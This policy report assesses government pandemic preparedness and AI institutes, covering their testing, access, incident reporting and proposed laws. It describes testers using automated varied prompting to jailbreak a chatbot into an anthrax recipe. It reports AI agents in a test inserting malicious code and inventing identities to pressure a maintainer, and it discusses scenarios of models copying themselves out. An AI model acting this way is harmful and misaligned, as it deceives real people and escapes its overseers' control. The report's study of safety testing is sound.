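Most of the deaths came in 2022, when a more infectious variant spread and both places relaxed their controls. Taiwan had been slow to vaccinate. Only about 1 per cent of people had received a first dose when an outbreak began in May 2021, and many of its oldest residents were still not fully protected a year later. Even so, each place had fewer than 700 deaths per million by the end of 2022, compared with about 3,000 in Britain. Keeping the virus out gave both places time to vaccinate most people before they were exposed to it.

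### What this says about a coordinating office

None of the cross-country studies tests whether a central office saves lives, because both measures combine dozens of capacities into one score. The 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues comes closest because it also reports correlations for individual parts of the index. A negative correlation means that countries with more of that capacity tended to have fewer deaths, after adjusting for age structure.

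| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Links between health and security authorities | −0.22 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last line concerns emergency operations centres, the closest thing in the index to a coordinating unit, and it shows practically no relationship. This is only weak evidence against such units, because the indicator mostly records whether a centre exists. A government with an active, experienced centre can score the same as one whose centre is unstaffed. The indicator for exercises has a similar problem, as the American score of zero illustrates. The figures are also not adjusted for income. Adjusting for it makes the link for hospital capacity, for example,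 much weaker.

The scores also do not measure whether leaders use the capacity they have. The White House closed its global health directorate in 2018, yet the United States ranked first in the 2019 GHS Index. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* answers critics by pointing to the index's main finding, that no country was fully prepared. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023) argues that failing to predict deaths does not make the measures invalid. That is a fair defence of a tool for finding gaps, but if a measure is not meant to predict deaths, a government cannot use a high score as evidence that it will prevent them.

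Taiwan and South Korea are stronger evidence for a coordinating unit than the correlations are. Both had a body with a clear task, legal powers and recent practice. But Taiwan's command centre and South Korea's disease agency both belonged to the health system, and neither covered extreme risks in general. The two cases therefore support a specialised body with emergency powers more than a chief risk officer alongside the prime minister. They are also only two cases, and people remember them because they went well.

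A better study would follow the same countries over time, as *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) did for 191 countries. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. This removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, that distort a simple comparison. According to Boyd and colleagues, the study found that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. The method suits vaccination because countries recorded vaccination rates before the pandemic as well as during it.

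Researchers could apply the same method to coordinating offices by studying ordinary outbreaks, which are more frequent than pandemics. They would record how long each country took to detect an outbreak, report it and begin a response, both before and after some countries opened an office. Suppose detection time fell from 30 days to 15 in countries with a new office, and from 30 to 22 in similar countries without one. Researchers would credit the office with 7 of the 15 days gained. The main difficulty is that offices tend to open just after a bad outbreak. Comparing these countries with others that had an equally bad outbreak but opened no office would partly address this.

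Random assignment would give better evidence than comparing countries. No country will decide at random whether to have a national office, but a government could do so for local ones. If England gradually extends its local Chief Resilience Officers beyond the first five areas, it could choose the next areas at random and give every area the same unannounced exercise a year later. This would test whether putting one person in charge of coordination gets supplies delivered and staff in place sooner, which supporters of these offices have so far mostly assumed. It would not show how a prime minister would behave in a pandemic.

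## Whether government AI institutes improve preparedness

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks. These institutes are the newest government offices set up to deal with a possible catastrophe. They fit the argument for specialised bodies, since an emergency agency could not do the testing. Covid-19 let researchers compare how well countries' preparations worked, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the institutes' record so far consists of the flaws they have found, the warnings they have given and the access to models they have gained or lost.

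### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were growing quickly, with large consequences for national security. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the science ministry.

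In early 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new mandate as broader, but DIGIT reported that the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. The change was probably an improvement for catastrophic risk.

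The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn up to £145,000. Many gave up far larger salaries at AI companies, so the institute relies on people who will accept a pay cut for a few years.

Its testers try to make models misbehave. In one session that The Star describes, a chatbot refused to help make anthrax, so the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied questions until it gave a full recipe. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers then tell the developer, which tries to fix the problem. Other tests measure what models can do, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

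The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. It is also unclear how much information the testers get. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training. In that case, the testers could find bad behaviour but would struggle to explain its cause.

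### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* describes its purpose as understanding AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

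The body took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The same small staff also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

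The centre expected about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. The British institute's yearly budget is nearly nine times as much, about $88 million at the exchange rate in that article, although American companies make most of the leading models.

In November 2026 the Associated Press described the centre as tiny. It also found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could give the testers more influence, because the White House has made the main decisions about releases, but it could also make them less willing to deliver unwelcome results.

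Some of the centre's work is still public. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale has worked with the centre to produce a test of chemistry risks.

In June, a House committee approved a bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, that would give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would prevent a minister from abolishing the centre, but the White House pandemic office had the same protection and still lost all its staff.

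### Europe's legal powers and Singapore's university centre

Unlike the British and American bodies, the European Union's AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the EU's AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

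The Office has had these powers for only four months and is not known to have fined a company or forced a model's withdrawal. The Act's duties also apply mostly to models that a company puts on the European market. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, The Star reports. The Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, but the episode suggests that expertise and good relations can secure access that a market regulator would not get.

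Singapore chose a cheaper arrangement in 2024, giving the role of national AI institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that tests models and studies how to make them more reliable.

| Body | Opened | Resources | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | 2023 | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | No |
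| CAISSI, United States | 2023, under another name | About $10 million in 2026 | No |
| AI Office, European Union | 2024 | Over 125 staff, many working on other parts of the AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | 2024, in this role | A university research centre | No |

### What the institutes can take credit for

The British institute has by far the longest public record. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that Britain had also helped companies fix flaws before the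 systems were widely used.

Outsiders can only partly check whether the institute improves preparedness. It keeps much of its research private, which is reasonable when a report explains how to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. But there is no public list of flaws, even a redacted one, that gives each flaw's date, its severity and whether the fix worked.

| Claim about the British institute | Whose word it rests on |
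|---|---|
| It had tested over 30 models by December 2025 | The institute's, though it has published many of the results |
| It found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested | The institute's; a newspaper described one successful attempt |
| It found dozens of flaws before release | The ministry's |
| Companies fixed flaws that it reported | The government's and the institute's |
| Other governments and testers use its software | Outside commentators'; anyone can download the software |
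| Ministers acted on one of its tests | Public documents |
| It changed a company's decision to release a model | No known case |

Ministers' use of the Mythos test is the best-documented link between an institute's work and a government's behaviour. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Later in April, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to businesses about the threat. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* reports that their letter cited the test and urged companies to improve their defences. The letter, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, tells companies to plan for AI's abilities to grow rapidly over the next year. Nobody has measured how many companies changed anything after reading it. None of the foresight units or guardians has a comparable case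 on AI or pandemics.

The AI Security Institute's software may prove as useful as its tests. Inspect, its free tool for running evaluations, saves other bodies from writing their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use it. The institute has also published research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

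The institute also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company restricts a model because a test shows it is good at hacking, defenders may therefore have only about half a year to repair their software before similar abilities are freely available. The institutes can always test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after it is too late to stop their release.

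Testing can itself cause harm. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covers an incident that the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a routine test, AI agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The institute acknowledged that these actions targeted real people and organisations, and in October it described changes it had made to the security of its tests and the work still to do. It deserves some credit for detecting and publishing the incident and for testing later models for similar behaviour, but its own test gave the agents the opportunity to act this way.

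When a government did influence a release in 2026, its testers do not seem to have made the decision. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 and was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. The centre's tests may have informed these decisions, but nobody outside the government can tell.

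### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the British institute lost access to new American models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until American agencies had finished their own tests, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to make American systems secure first because "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

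The White House soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with the British before release. The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

The 17-day gap did little lasting damage, but it came without warning and Britain had no legal means of ending it. The companies also followed a request that had no known basis in statute. The American government can get them to comply informally because they operate under its laws and want its contracts, but Britain has much less leverage. A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but a company facing conflicting demands from that law and the White House might delay the model's British release.

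*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a magazine article from the same month, suggests that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. It has to stay close enough to AI companies to see their models but independent enough to criticise them.

### Who would act in an AI emergency

Testing is meant to stop a dangerous model from causing harm, while preparedness limits the harm if testing fails. An institute can be excellent at testing without having any role in preparedness.

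*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments stop ranking AI risks by likelihood, which experts cannot agree on, and instead work out what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. The paper gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. However likely this is, a government would have to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and which law would let it order the computers shut down.

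Under this method, planners first collect scenarios that are as varied as possible, including both deliberate and accidental harm. The paper has 28, in four groups: loss of control over AI, seizures of power that use AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Planners then list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The paper lists 65. For each capability in each scenario, they ask whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what side effects it would have. Finally, the government picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. It might prioritise those that help in the most scenarios without doing much damage, or insure only against the very worst scenarios.

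The researchers tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13, and that some scenarios involving loss of control needed as many as 12, with no substitute for any of them. A partial set might then be worth very little. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, the probability of having them all would be

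0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

or 28 per cent. These results are only illustrative, because the team rated the capabilities itself, with no more than two ratings for each. The method has more support than the numbers, since Britain and the United States already plan for other emergencies in a similar way.

Coordination ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both measures are cheap, and neither requires people to agree first on how dangerous AI is.

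Britain has not named such a lead. Its register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible sudden emergency, and the paper reports that the national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The yearly check of the country's 23 response capabilities could cover AI, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of each department. The AI Security Institute would presumably advise on the model, the National Cyber Security Centre would help with an attack, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. This arrangement is plausible, but the three bodies would have to settle who makes decisions while the model was still spreading. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced changes to legislation and new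 arrangements for responding to incidents. These could fill part of the gap, at least for security threats.

The United States has had more practice, though through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, rather than its testing centre. CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on cybersecurity incidents in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. Neither government is known to have published a plan for a loss of control over AI or to have held a national exercise on one.

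Reporting rules are developing faster than response plans. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an EU duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2026. The Straits Times reports that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. California's reports go to the state's emergency agency, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. This at least informs the people who manage emergencies. But Mengesha and colleagues object that such rules assume the recipient can trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage, and nobody has shown that a state emergency agency could do any of this with an AI model.

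Other countries have similar gaps. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had set up institutions, but at most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They also found clear weaknesses in emergency response and cross-border exercises, though they could have missed confidential plans.

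An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), explains why companies will not solve this alone. Readiness for a crisis is a public good, and a company that commits in advance to a costly response gives up freedom that its rivals keep. The paper proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to given scenarios. A cloud company might then discover before a crisis that its plan depended on a government order that no official had the power to give. To discourage empty promises, the registry could require a deposit that a company would lose if it did not respond as planned.

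### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to give the American government legal powers over advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* on the news site Transformer. None had become law. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

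| Bill | Main supporter | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | The revised text sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for harm their models unintentionally did to others, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

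The MONITOR Act would control releases most strictly, because a company would have to wait for a decision before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would deal better with dangers that arise earlier. For example, an on-site evaluator might notice a model copying itself out of a company's computers before the company sought approval to release it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, when several more generations of models would probably be in use.

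All three bills would put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote American business. One reason to doubt this arrangement is that Congress ended a similar one in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission largely because critics thought that promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating its safety. The new regulator would also need far more testers than $10 million a year can pay for. If Congress granted the powers without the money to hire them, officials would have to rely on the companies' own tests when deciding whether to approve or block models.

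### The scientific panel and the network of institutes

The United Nations General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise the evidence in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. Like the bodies that review climate science, the panel can give governments a common account of the dangers, but it does not test models and could not coordinate a response to an accident.

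The institutes have a network that began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name, and they now say it works on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They run joint tests to check whether different teams get the same results from the same model. Singapore led one on how AI agents handle fraud and sensitive information in several languages. These tests are useful because a government can rely on an ally's test only if both measure the same thing.

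The network of AI institutes has no known equivalent of the asteroid warning system, in which members must act once the chance of impact reaches 1 per cent. Each institute decides for itself when a finding is serious enough to share. Some scholars propose a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes the common objection that AI is digital and hard to detect.

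### Whether voluntary access can reduce risk

Sunak defended the British institute by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under a voluntary system, though, companies still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

Supporters of voluntary access reply that companies have good reasons to cooperate. Companies get free expert testing, and fixing a flaw before release is much cheaper than fixing it after a scandal. A company is also likely to be more open with an adviser than with a regulator that could fine it for what it reveals. The institute has also moved faster than legislation could. It was testing models within months of its creation, while the EU began work on its AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

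These arguments are convincing for flaws that the company also wants to fix, such as a chatbot that gives out weapon recipes. They are much weaker when a repair would be expensive or would delay a release while a rival is about to launch. An institute with only an advisory role can then do no more than object, and if it objects publicly, the company may not give it access to the next model. There is no publicly known case in which the British institute advised against a release and the company either went ahead or gave way. A case with either outcome would be better evidence about voluntary access than many more examples of repaired flaws.

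Legal powers would help most in those cases, but they don't replace expertise. A regulator that could demand any model but had nobody able to test it would reduce risk no more than one without access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, accept that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't require early access, including setting standards for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. This would make the institute harder to sideline, but it would not give Britain more control over the release of a dangerous model.

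Better records could settle part of the dispute. The institute needs to show which flaws the company would have missed, and there is a simple way to estimate this if both sides keep lists. Suppose a company finds 60 flaws in a model, the institute separately finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The company found 24 of the institute's 40, or 60 per cent, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all flaws. The total would then be about

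60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The institute found 16 flaws that the company had missed, and about 24 remain that neither found. If only one of the institute's 40 flaws had been new, its testing would have added almost nothing, though its annual report could still have listed all 40. The estimate of 100 flaws in total assumes that the two teams search independently. If both try the obvious attacks first, their lists overlap more and the true total is higher than 100.

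The institute could publish such figures without naming companies or describing the flaws. It could also test each model again after the repairs and report how much longer an attack took. If testers needed six hours before a repair and 60 afterwards, the repair slowed them down, although a determined criminal might have more time. Outsiders could also check whether the models that Britain could not test in September had more flaws at release than models the institute had seen. With so few models, and with American agencies testing them in the meantime, the result would be only suggestive.

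Even good records would not resolve the largest uncertainty, which is how much the institute's work reduces the chance of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on how to model the risks of advanced AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system. So the institute might prove that it had removed 16 flaws in every 100 without anyone being able to work out the reduction in risk. It is easier to test whether a government could respond to a catastrophe. An unannounced exercise, in which a fictional AI model escapes on a Friday evening, would show within a day whether anyone knew who was in charge.
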